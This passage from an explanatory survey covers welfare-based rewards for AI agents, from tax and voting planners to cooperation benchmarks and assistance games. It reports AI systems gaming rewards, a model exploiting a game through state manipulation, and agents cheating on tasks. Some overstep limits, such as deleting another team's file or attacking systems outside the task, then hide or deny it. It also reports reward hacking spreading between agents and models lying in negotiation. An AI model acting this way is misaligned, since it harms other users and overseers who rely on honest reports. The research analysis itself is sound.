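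This is encouraging for agents that meet their equals. But the program always aims to maximise its own reward, and it stops giving weight to the other player's reward whenever the other player will give way. An owner who wanted an agent to treat weak partners fairly would have to restrict the functions it can choose from. The egalitarian and fairness functions also depend on the scale of each player's rewards, so misreporting could still distort the outcome unless the designers normalise the rewards.

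### When the other parties adapt

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) define cooperation as the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids harmful ones, and selects again as circumstances change. They argue that it isn't a task an agent can solve by optimising against a fixed world. People, institutions and other programs respond to a new system, so the situation it trained for may disappear once it is in use.

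They call optimisation *self-undermining* when the change to a policy that most improves its training score makes it perform worse after deployment. They show formally that this happens when other parties respond strongly enough to the policy, in ways that harm the agent. This could happen to the companies dividing ten units. An agent trained on past negotiations, in which nobody invested in fallbacks, would learn that the Nash product gives each side 5. Once the companies know that a bargaining program uses this rule, both have reason to invest, and each is left with 4.

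Trivedi and colleagues argue that designers can't predict such responses well enough to train for them, because no past data can show how people will behave once a new kind of system is in wide use, people also react to being predicted, and there are too many possible interactions to handle. They think even perfect prediction wouldn't be enough, because an arrangement lasts only while the people under it accept it as legitimate. Any fixed objective settles disagreements about values that open societies deliberately leave open, and the people affected need a way to contest the result.

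The argument about adaptation is a convincing warning against training on fixed opponents, but it doesn't show that adaptation always hurts, because the proof assumes that the responses are harmful. In Clifton and Riché's experiments, the exploiter adapted to the threat of punishment by cooperating. Their welfare function also applied to learning algorithms, so a target can stay fixed while the agents pursuing it keep changing their behaviour.

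Defenders of welfare functions can also point to the appendix of the same paper. To define the risk that a new system will push society into a worse equilibrium, Trivedi and colleagues subtract the welfare of the new equilibrium from that of the old one. They suggest measuring welfare by the sum of the parties' values or by the lowest of them, and say that the welfare of the equilibrium is the relevant objective. They could hardly avoid this, since calling one equilibrium better than another requires a standard of comparison. The choice of standard matters for them too. In the concert game, moving from Bach to Stravinsky lowers the sum from 5 to 4 but raises the lowest payoff from 1 to 2, so the change is a harm by the first measure and an improvement by the second.

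This reply shows that their account needs a welfare function too, but it doesn't show that agents should train on one. A function that people use only to compare outcomes afterwards is under far less optimisation pressure than one that agents maximise, and people can revise it when they disagree with its rankings. Defenders who still want to train on a welfare function could follow the paper's proposal to test with counterparts that adapt. For a bargaining rule, those counterparts should be able to change their fallbacks, misreport their utilities and refuse the agreed welfare function.

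## A tax planner rewarded for social welfare

One way to test a welfare function against people who adapt is to build a small economy in which everyone learns. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) put one learning agent, the planner, in charge of income tax and rewarded it according to a measure of social welfare. The other agents work and trade for their own benefit. The planner sets how much of their income they keep but can't choose their actions.

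### Two learning loops

Four workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. A house pays its builder between 11.3 and 22.2 coins, depending on the builder's skill. A worker's utility falls with effort and rises with coins, though each extra coin adds less than the one before. Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of a year the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end the workers share the revenue equally. The planner sees how many coins each worker has, but not their skill or effort.

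In the inner loop, the workers learn how to earn a living under the current taxes. In the outer loop, the planner adjusts the taxes and learns from the social outcome. Despite their names, the loops run at the same time, and each continually changes the learning problem in the other. To keep training stable, the researchers first let the workers learn without taxes, then gradually raised the highest permitted rate from 10 to 100 percent.

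### What the reward values

The planner's reward is

equality × productivity

Productivity is the total number of coins the workers own. Equality is 1 − *G* × *N*/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of workers and *G* is the Gini index. The Gini index is the average gap between two workers' wealth, divided by twice the average wealth. Equality is 1 when everyone owns the same amount and 0 when one worker owns everything.

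If two people have 10 coins each, equality is 1 and productivity is 20, so the score is 20. If one has 30 and the other has 10, equality is 0.5 and productivity is 40, so the score is again 20. People disagree about which society is better, but the formula rates them equally, and the agents in the simulated economy had no say in choosing it.

For two people, the score is always twice the poorer person's wealth, so 1,000 coins and 10 coins also score 20. For four people, multiplying out the formula gives

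2 × poorest + 4/3 × second poorest + 2/3 × second richest + 0 × richest

The richest worker's wealth therefore counts only as something to tax. Neth's argument about omitted parties implies that a planner with full control would take all it could from that worker until someone else became the richest. The worker's protection is that it can stop working if taxes are too high. Destroying the worker's coins wouldn't raise the score, so this formula is safer than one that rewards equality alone.

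Zheng and colleagues note that their planner can be trained on any welfare function. But Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) point out in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that even an unweighted average implies a view about how benefits should be distributed.

### Comparison with other tax policies

The researchers compared the planner with a free market that has no taxes, the US federal tax schedule of 2018, and a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001:

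tax rate = (1 − *w*)/(1 − *w* + *a* × *e*)

Here *w* is the weight society gives to people above a certain income, and *a* describes how incomes are distributed around that level. The *elasticity* *e* is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep after tax rises by 1 percent. The best tax rate is lower when people respond more strongly to taxes.

The learned planner scored 16 percent higher than the Saez formula, which came second. Compared with the free market, equality was 47 percent higher and productivity 11 percent lower, so the overall score was about 31 percent higher. A later version, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), reports smaller leads over Saez of 12 percent with four workers and 8.6 percent with ten. In a simple economy where everyone decides only once, which fits Saez's assumptions, the planner arrived at nearly the same taxes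 as the formula, which is good evidence that the training method works.

The original comparison favours the planner somewhat, because the Saez formula maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities but the test measured equality times productivity. In the later version, the researchers compensated by giving the formula whichever elasticity produced its best score. With four workers, the best value was about 3, whereas a standard estimate from the workers' incomes and taxes was 0.87. If *w* is 0.2 and *a* is 2, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 lowers the tax rate from 31 percent to 12 percent.

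Much of this mismatch arises because the formula assumes that people's responses to tax don't affect one another. In the simulation, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone when the tax rate on its top income rose. The prices of those materials fell, and so did the incomes of the poorest workers, who earned far too little to be in that tax bracket.

Zheng and colleagues also tested a fixed version of a learned tax schedule on people who played a simplified game for money. It roughly matched the Saez formula on equality times productivity and beat the free market. It may still be hard to persuade voters to accept such a schedule. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review co-written by one of the AI Economist's designers, notes that the planner in the original study taxed extra income at more than 50 percent at every income level, and at up to 80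 percent for people on lower incomes.

### Gaming by the governed and gaming by the planner

In such a system, the people or agents under a policy can exploit its rules for their own benefit (*gaming by the governed*), and the planner can hack its own reward (*gaming by the planner*). A better policy can reduce gaming by the governed, but reducing gaming by the planner requires a better reward or a less powerful planner.

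The workers gamed the taxes by timing their income. Highly skilled workers learned to alternate between years of high and low earnings, which pays off when the tax rate falls as income rises. Suppose a worker earns 200 coins over two years:

| Tax schedule | Total tax if it earns 100 each year | Total tax if it earns 200 in one year and nothing in the other |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on the first 100 coins, 20% above that | 100 | 70 |
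| 20% on the first 100 coins, 50% above that | 40 | 70 |

Zheng and colleagues saw this behaviour under the Saez formula and the learned schedule, but not under the US schedule, whose rates rise with income. In the later version, the learned schedule taxed incomes between 39 and 160 coins at its highest rates and incomes between 160 and 510 coins at much lower ones, so a worker could pay less tax by concentrating its earnings in a few years.

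The learned schedule still did best. Its 16 percent lead already includes the effect of tax avoidance, since the workers could shift their income throughout training. The planner never closed the loophole, presumably because closing it would have lowered social welfare overall.

The planner could adapt to this kind of gaming because its reward depended on the coins workers actually owned, and moving income between years doesn't hide any coins. If workers could conceal their wealth, they would not only avoid the tax but also falsify the reward the planner learns from.

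The planner itself can game its reward, because the reward counts coins but not effort. A tax schedule under which two people earn 11 coins each in twelve hours scores higher than one under which they earn 10 each in eight. Workers are free to stop, which limits how far the planner can exploit this. In the experiments with people, the learned schedule also beat all three alternatives on a second measure that does count effort and gives more weight to the poor, which is mildly reassuring. Zheng and colleagues worry more about the planner's owners, who could manipulate a future version to increase inequality and then present the result as the AI's advice.

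### Rewarding a planner for votes

A designer who doesn't want to choose a welfare formula can ask the people affected to judge the results. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) rewarded a planner for winning votes.

Four people play a game of ten rounds. In each round they receive coins and decide how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60 percent, and the planner divides it among them. One player gets 10 coins per round, and the other three all get the same amount, between 2 and 10. If everyone receives an equal share of the fund, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin they contribute, so the game is a social dilemma.

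The researchers compared the planner with three standard rules. Suppose the richer player contributes all 10 of its coins, while the other three have 4 each and contribute 2. The fund grows from 16 to 25.6 coins:

| Rule | Richer player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian (equal shares) | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Libertarian (in proportion to coins contributed) | 16 | 3.2 |
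| Liberal egalitarian (in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed) | 10.24 | 5.12 |

Each rule has a drawback. Contributions decline over time under equal shares, and the libertarian rule preserves the initial inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule gives the richer player almost no profit on its 10 coins. In an experiment, richer players' contributions did not rise under this rule.

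Training a planner on live voters would have taken too long, so the researchers built simulated players that imitated how earlier participants had played and voted. The planner learned to win these players' votes. New participants then played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted on which to play again for money.

| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
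| Human referees who had practised for about an hour | 62.4% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Planner trained on self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |

The learned rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one but gave almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. It did not reliably beat the liberal egalitarian rule when the starting amounts were most unequal.

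### How votes can mislead a planner

The most obvious problem is that a majority can vote to exploit a minority. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding protection for minorities to the reward. They consider it less serious in their game because the disadvantaged players were the majority. The richer player could also resist exploitation by refusing to contribute.

The planner trained on self-interested simulated players misjudged that defence. When players started with unequal amounts, it gave most of the fund to the three poorer players. Real players with more coins soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, including the poorer ones. This is close to gaming by the planner, because its policy had presumably won the votes of simulated players but lost among real ones.

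Even the more realistic simulated voters were a proxy for people's preferences. Their votes depended on what they received from the fund as a fraction of their starting coins, because that fraction best predicted real votes. A coin paid to someone who started with 2 coins therefore counted five times as much as one paid to someone who started with 10.

The measure also ignores the coins that players keep. A simulated voter would prefer a rule under which it contributed 10 coins and got 9 back over one that led it to keep all 10. So a planner could win simulated votes by encouraging contributions that lose the players money. The final vote among new participants is a useful safeguard against this.

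These voters had no reason to vote strategically, because each rule's chance of being used again equalled its share of the vote. Single-winner elections don't have this property. Tacchetti and colleagues add that people who know their behaviour will train a planner may change it to influence the outcome. They would be gaming the system by corrupting the planner's reward. Tacchetti and colleagues also note that counting votes leaves out much of democracy, including deliberation and representative leadership.

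### Language models as taxpayers and planners

More recent studies use language models for both the households and the planner. In *TaxAgent*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) simulated 50 households over ten years and also measured success as equality times productivity. Their planner did about as well as the Saez and US tax schedules for the first 40 months and better after that, which agrees with the earlier finding that an adaptive planner can beat fixed rules.

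The trade-off behind that finding disappeared in TaxAgent. In the AI Economist, the free market was the most productive system and the least equal, but in TaxAgent it did badly on both productivity and equality, with unemployment above 10 percent. Whether taxes reduce output therefore depends on how the researchers built the simulated economy. TaxAgent's score leaves out inflation, which ran at about 8 percent under the learned planner and was lowest under the Saez formula.

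*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used up to 100 language-model workers with occupations and opinions based on US census data. Its language-model planner raised social welfare by 93 percent over the US tax schedule, but a tuned Saez schedule raised it by 114 percent. The paper's abstract reports an improvement over Saez, but the tuned Saez schedules did better in both main comparisons. The researchers found those schedules by adjusting the language model's solution, so the two methods may work best together.

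A serious weakness of the welfare function is that a planner could raise its reward by discouraging work. The function divides each worker's utility by that worker's pre-tax income and adds up the results. A worker who earns 100 and has a utility of 50 adds 0.5 to the score. If higher taxes led the same worker to earn 50 and have a utility of 30, the worker would be worse off but would add 0.6. The headline comparisons couldn't reveal this kind of gaming, because they judged every tax schedule by the same formula.

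Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect one of themselves as planner each year. In a group of three, two workers kept voting each other into power, and the third ended up with about 25 percent less utility. This is the majority problem that Koster and colleagues warned about. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose and fell with the quality of the winner's policy.

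The two forms of gaming are hard to separate in elections of this kind because the planner is also a taxpayer. In one example from the paper, a candidate who runs a business proposes a tax plan that "keeps my reinvestment margin high while sounding fair to the median voter". Both studies used small language models, so more capable candidates might be much better at writing such plans.

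## Scoring language-model agents on cooperation

The tax and voting planners trained directly on their welfare scores. A developer can also show such a score to a language model as feedback while asking it to maximise something else. Gallego (2026) tried this with two social-dilemma games in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, then asked a model to find ways of cheating at one of the games.

### Feedback on how the group is doing

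Gallego had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write programs that choose an agent's moves. Ten agents ran the same program for 1,000 steps, and the model then received the results and rewrote the program, up to three times. One game was a version of Cleanup, the river-cleaning game described earlier, in which agents gained 1 point per apple and lost 1 per cleaning shot. In the other game, Gathering, apples grew back by themselves and agents could knock one another out for 25 steps.

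Half the time, the model saw only the average reward per agent. Otherwise it also saw four social measures:

- **Efficiency:** the group's total reward per step.
- **Equality:** how evenly the agents shared the reward, with 1 for equal shares.
- **Sustainability:** the average step at which agents collected rewards, which is about 500 for a steady harvest.
- **Peace:** the average number of agents still in play.

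The instructions were to maximise reward per agent in both cases. The extra measures helped most in Cleanup:

| Model and feedback | Efficiency | Equality | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reward only | 1.14 | −0.47 | 233 |
| Claude, reward and social measures | 1.37 | 0.09 | 295 |
| Gemini, reward only | 1.79 | 0.13 | 386 |
| Gemini, reward and social measures | 2.75 | 0.54 | 433 |

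According to Gallego, the same disappointing reward can have two opposite causes. If too few agents clean, waste stops the apples from growing, and if too many do, the reward lost to cleaning exceeds the reward it brings. Low sustainability points to the first problem and low equality to the second, because the cleaners lose reward while the others eat. Models that saw these measures wrote programs that sent out more cleaners as waste built up. When models saw only the reward, a typical program let only four of the ten agents ever clean.

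Adding the social measures barely changed efficiency in Gathering, where the reward already showed what to fix. The gains in Cleanup are uncertain because each condition had only three independent runs and Gemini's results with and without the measures overlapped.

These measures were useful for diagnosis, but they would make poor targets. Agents that did nothing for 900 steps and then picked every apple would score about 950 for sustainability, nearly twice as much as steady harvesters. Equality here is 1 minus the Gini index, which stops making sense when the group's total reward is negative. If two agents lose 5 and 10, the index is −1/6 and equality is about 1.17, which is higher than the score of 1 they would get for equal gains.

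### Two ways to cheat at Cleanup

Gallego's programs could read the game's live data, such as the positions of apples and waste. A checker rejected any program that tried to open files or use the network, but it couldn't distinguish reading a value from changing it. When Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit the game, the model found five attacks of two kinds.

*State manipulation* changes facts about the agents. A program could move its own agent straight onto an apple, or set its rivals' time-outs so that they never returned. *Dynamics bypass* overrides the processes that make the game a dilemma. A program could delete the waste at every step without paying to clean it, or make every apple reappear at once. One agent used each attack while the other nine played normally:

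| Attack | Attacker's reward among simple apple collectors | Attacker's reward among optimised players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 104 |
| Jump onto apples | 34 | 1,000 |
| Disable rivals | 103 | 103 |
| Delete waste | 765 | 765 |
| Create apples | 999 | 999 |
| Combined | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Jumping onto apples worked far better among the optimised players because they cleaned the river, so there were many more apples to take. Disabling those players gained the attacker nothing, because nobody was left to clean.

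The attacks on the game's dynamics are more worrying for anyone who scores cooperation, because they improved the social measures. Creating apples among the simple collectors raised efficiency to 5.99, more than twice the best average for honest programs. The attacker took 999 of the roughly 5,990 apples' worth of reward, and the other nine agents averaged about 555 each. Judged by results alone, this looks like outstanding cooperation. Deleting the waste record cleans the river in a simulation, but the equivalent at a real treatment works would be editing the pollution readings, which would leave the water polluted.

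Gallego saw no such cheating in the main experiments, so the attacks show what a capable model can do when asked but are weak evidence of how often it would cheat unprompted. Giving the programs a read-only copy of the game would probably have blocked all five attacks. The case still fits the earlier argument that each new tool adds something for the evaluation to check.

### What ordinary training does to cooperation

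Gallego changed only the programs and left the language models fixed. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained the models themselves, using reinforcement learning to make open models from several families maximise their own reward against copies of themselves in three two-player games. Every model family ended up playing greedily in every game, even though the models started out fairly cooperative in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

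In a new game called Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. In each round, private hands of rock, paper or scissors determine which player values a coin at 10 and which values it at 1. The players exchange messages, then each asks for a number of coins. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game scales both requests down proportionally.

If the player who values the coins less asks for none, the payoffs are 100 and 0, so each player averages 50 over many rounds. If both ask for all ten coins, each gets five, and the payoffs of 50 and 5 average 27.5. The trained models told each other the truth about their hands but then both asked for all ten coins, so they settled at an average of exactly 27.5.

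Training each player on the sum of both payoffs solved this, but produced agents that greedy ones could exploit. Piche and colleagues therefore adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which keeps each agent's own payoff as its reward but changes how it learns. Ordinary training reinforces an action according to its *advantage*, meaning how much better it turned out than expected. Advantage Alignment reinforces it by

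*A*₁ + βγ × *P* × *A*₂

Here *A*₁ is the action's advantage for the agent and *A*₂ is its advantage for the partner. *P* is the sum of the agent's own earlier advantages, with recent ones counting for more. The designer chooses β, and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose βγ is 1, and a generous action takes 1 from the agent and gives its partner 2. If the agent has been doing well, with *P* = 2, the total is −1 + 4 = 3, so training reinforces generosity. If it has been doing badly, with *P* = −2, the total is −5, so training discourages it. The agent learns to treat its partner well while the relationship is going well and to retaliate when it isn't, much like tit-for-tat.

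These are the average payoffs in Trust-and-Split, where full cooperation would give each player 50:

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on the sum | Trained on the sum | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Trained on the sum | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
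| Advantage Alignment | Trained on the sum | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Advantage Alignment gives up some cooperation for a good deal of protection against exploitation. In a harder test, the researchers froze one player and trained a new agent to earn as much as possible against it. The new agent learned to cooperate with an Advantage Alignment agent, but when the frozen player was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, it learned to take most of the reward, sometimes by lying about which hand beats which.

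The last row of the table shows that the Advantage Alignment agents somewhat exploit partners that always cooperate. This makes sense because their reward is still only their own payoff. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with a different model family broke down. The method also requires the partner's advantages during training. A developer who trains both players can supply these, but separate owners would again have to report their rewards honestly.

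### Making cooperation pay

Changing the rules of the game avoids retraining the models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this with six language models, each told to maximise its own points. The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players do best together if both name a high price, but each gains by slightly undercutting the other.

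The researchers tested four mechanisms:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with an 80 percent chance of another round each time.
- **Reputation:** players change partners but can see a new partner's recent moves.
- **Mediation:** players can let a neutral program choose for them, after voting on its rules.
- **Contracts:** players vote on a set of payments that depend on what each of them does, and it takes effect if they accept it.

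A mediator for the Prisoner's Dilemma could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. With the payoffs used earlier, two players who delegate get 3 each. A player who delegates while the other defects gets 1, the same as they would get by defecting. So delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player also delegates.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can support full cooperation in equilibrium, provided that repeated games are likely enough to continue and reputations include the records of past partners. Unlike the earlier theorem on contracts, this one leaves universal defection as a possible equilibrium too. In practice, the mechanisms differed widely. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates:

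| Mechanism | Equal mix of the six models | After selection for high earners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own moves | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, including past partners' records | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common. Without a mechanism, this removed the few cooperators, but with one it mostly removed models that played badly, such as GPT-4o, which often failed to delegate to a mediator when it should have. Encouragingly, this suggests that competitive pressure can support cooperation once the rules reward it. But selection among six fixed models applies much weaker pressure than training new models to exploit the mechanism would.

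Reputation worked surprisingly poorly. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record, and extra information about past partners made things worse. A mechanism that works in theory can evidently fail because the players don't use it as the theory assumes.

An individual model's score is also a poor guide to how cooperative it is. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, because contracts let players collect payments from one another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, and the researchers describe it as sometimes "overly nice". A developer who chose models by this score would favour good negotiators, and perhaps exploitative ones.

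### A market with saboteurs

*CoopEval* had no players meant to cause harm. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) added such players to a simulated market. Eighteen agents, all running the language model DeepSeek-V3, each made one of three goods. An agent lost 1 for each unit it made and gained 3 for each unit it consumed of the other two goods. An agent that made two units and swapped them for one unit of each other good would gain 4 overall. But in any trade, the agent accepting an offer could take the goods and deliver nothing.

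The market ran for 200 rounds. Simple programs that always cheated joined in three waves, until they made up 16 of the 34 traders. The figures are the average honest agent's total gains over each period:

| Mechanism | First 50 rounds, no cheats | Last 50 rounds, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Choosing one's own trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
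| A regulator that fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts for individual trades | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Formal complaints, for a fee | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Mediation did best because an agent could hand a trade to the mediator at no cost, and once both sides had done so, neither could cheat. Contracts, the most successful mechanism in *CoopEval*, did worse here than messages alone. Players in *CoopEval* voted on one contract for a single game, but the traders had to negotiate a new one for each exchange. Many contracts were never signed, and agents broke 21 percent of the signed contracts that came due. Agents completed 2,717 trades under contracts, compared with 12,563 when they could only send messages.

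Ng and Shen then attacked the mediated market with saboteurs run by the same language model, trying six versions of their instructions. The strongest version cut honest agents' gains by 13.3 percent. Its saboteurs mentioned real, verifiable trades, then added unverifiable claims about a trader's motives, such as that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else. They also made hundreds of tempting offers they never intended to honour.

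Ng and Shen conclude that mediation can be "bent but not broken", but they ran each condition only once, so the evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The first set of saboteurs raised honest agents' gains by 14 percent, a change as large as the damage from the strongest attack. Ng and Shen think those saboteurs accidentally helped by trading more, but chance could explain either result. They also didn't try the strongest attack on a market without mediation, and the market with messages alone didn't collapse under the simple cheats, so it isn't clear how much of the resilience came from the mediator.

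### Cooperating against outsiders

All these scores count only the players' payoffs. Economists call it *collusion* when agents reach a cooperative equilibrium at the expense of people outside the game. Suppose the two shops from earlier earn 3 each when both keep prices high and 1 each when both undercut, and lower prices are worth 8 to their customers. If the shops move from low prices to high ones, their total rises from 2 to 6 and the customers lose 8, but the *CoopEval* score would rise from 0 to 1. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge the risk of collusion and advise caution in using their results.

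Pricing programs can learn to collude without anyone intending it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Each program was trained only to maximize its own firm's profit, started with no information about the market, and could communicate only through its prices. With two firms, profits typically ended up 70 to 90 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

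To test whether prices were high simply because the programs had failed to learn to compete, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and then both gradually returned to the high price. The temporary price war made undercutting unprofitable, which is how tit-for-tat supports cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn this, which limits what we can conclude about real markets. However, agents that already understand pricing might need far fewer.

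A method that makes agents better at rewarding cooperation and punishing defection could therefore also make them better at collusion. Adding the customers' payoffs to the score would reveal the harm in this example, but someone first has to notice that the game should include the customers.

### How often current models cheat

Cheating on assigned tasks is easier to measure than collusion. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios of ordinary work. It puts Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, at 8.0 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports several of the tracker's other results:

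| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The test counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and overstepping limits. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. The agent failed to cooperate as well as cheating, since it completed its own task in a way that harmed another team.

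In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it had tested on cybersecurity tasks sometimes cheated, for instance by searching the internet for answers or attacking systems outside the task. Cheating rates ranged from 7.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). Most of the models did not admit to cheating when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

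The best current models therefore rarely cheat on Gray Swan's tasks, but an agent handling a thousand similar tasks a day would still cheat about eight times a day at a rate of 0.8 percent. These figures come from tests of one agent at a time.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that share their work can pick up one another's cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave language-model agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade the tricks needed to pass it. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code and fail the test.

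When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams that could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Among agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, it cheats in 4.1 percent of Gray Swan's runs, so a model's record in one setting is an unreliable guide to its behavior in another.

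Vaid considers two explanations for why cheating spreads. An accepted cheat may look like permission, or it may show agents a method that works. The experiments support both. One sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat, with no example to copy. Cheating also spread when cheats were rejected. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34 percent of the agents who saw them still cheated.

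In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and labelled none of the submissions as accepted. On the first problem, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating. In smaller teams with one visible cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. When the record marked a cheat as accepted, however, most agents cheated despite a warning.

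Cheating carried over to new problems in some conditions but not others. Within one conversation, 70 percent of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on the next problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results may not apply to other work. They do expose a problem with rewarding agents for sharing and reusing one another's work, because sharing also spreads cheats.

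The models in these experiments didn't learn permanently from what they saw. A more speculative worry concerns agents that interact while at least one is still in training. If one agent's help or obstruction affects how well an agent in training performs, it also affects which habits training reinforces. An agent could in principle use this to steer another towards behaviour it prefers, including behaviour the developers don't want.

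Part of the argument has experimental support. Researchers already build agents that account for how they influence other agents' learning, a technique called opponent shaping. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* notes that this often leads to cooperation. In a benign example of one agent's conduct shaping another's training, new agents learned to cooperate with Piche and colleagues' frozen players. Piche and colleagues also cite work in which language-model agents steered opponents into exploitable positions.

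These experiments used simple games, and the researchers set up the influence deliberately. They don't show that a deployed model would try to shape another model's training on its own, or that it would have enough information about that training to succeed. Developers could reduce the risk by keeping other agents' behaviour from affecting a model's reward, but a model meant to learn cooperation has to learn from how others respond to it.

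## Leaving the reward uncertain in a game with a human

The rewards discussed so far all start from a formula chosen in advance, such as a sum of payoffs or a count of votes. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed leaving the formula open. A human and a machine play a game in which both receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it is. The machine has to work it out from what the human does. Researchers now usually call this an *assistance game*. The original name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring a reward function from observed behaviour.

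### One reward that only the human knows

An assistance game consists of:

- the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player, and the way those actions change the state
- a set of possible reward functions, each labelled by a parameter θ
- a *prior*, which gives a probability to each θ and starting state, and which both players know
- a discount factor γ

At the start, θ is drawn at random and shown only to the human. In each round, both players see the state, act, and observe each other's action. The intended behaviour is the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward. The human's policy can depend on θ, but the machine's policy can depend only on what the machine has seen.

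Because the players share a reward, neither can gain by departing alone from the best pair of policies, so that pair is also a Nash equilibrium. The same is true in the Prisoner's Dilemma when each player receives the sum of both payoffs. The remaining difficulty is that the machine isn't given the reward function it is supposed to maximise.

The designers still write down a list of candidate rewards, each with a probability. The machine's goal is always to maximise the human's reward, whichever candidate that turns out to be. If it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for that person, not to get coffee for itself.

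Sharing the reward also gives the human a reason to teach the machine. Suppose a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human makes two items while the machine watches, and then the machine makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a human working alone would make two staples. But a machine that saw this would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 on their own items, but the machine then makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

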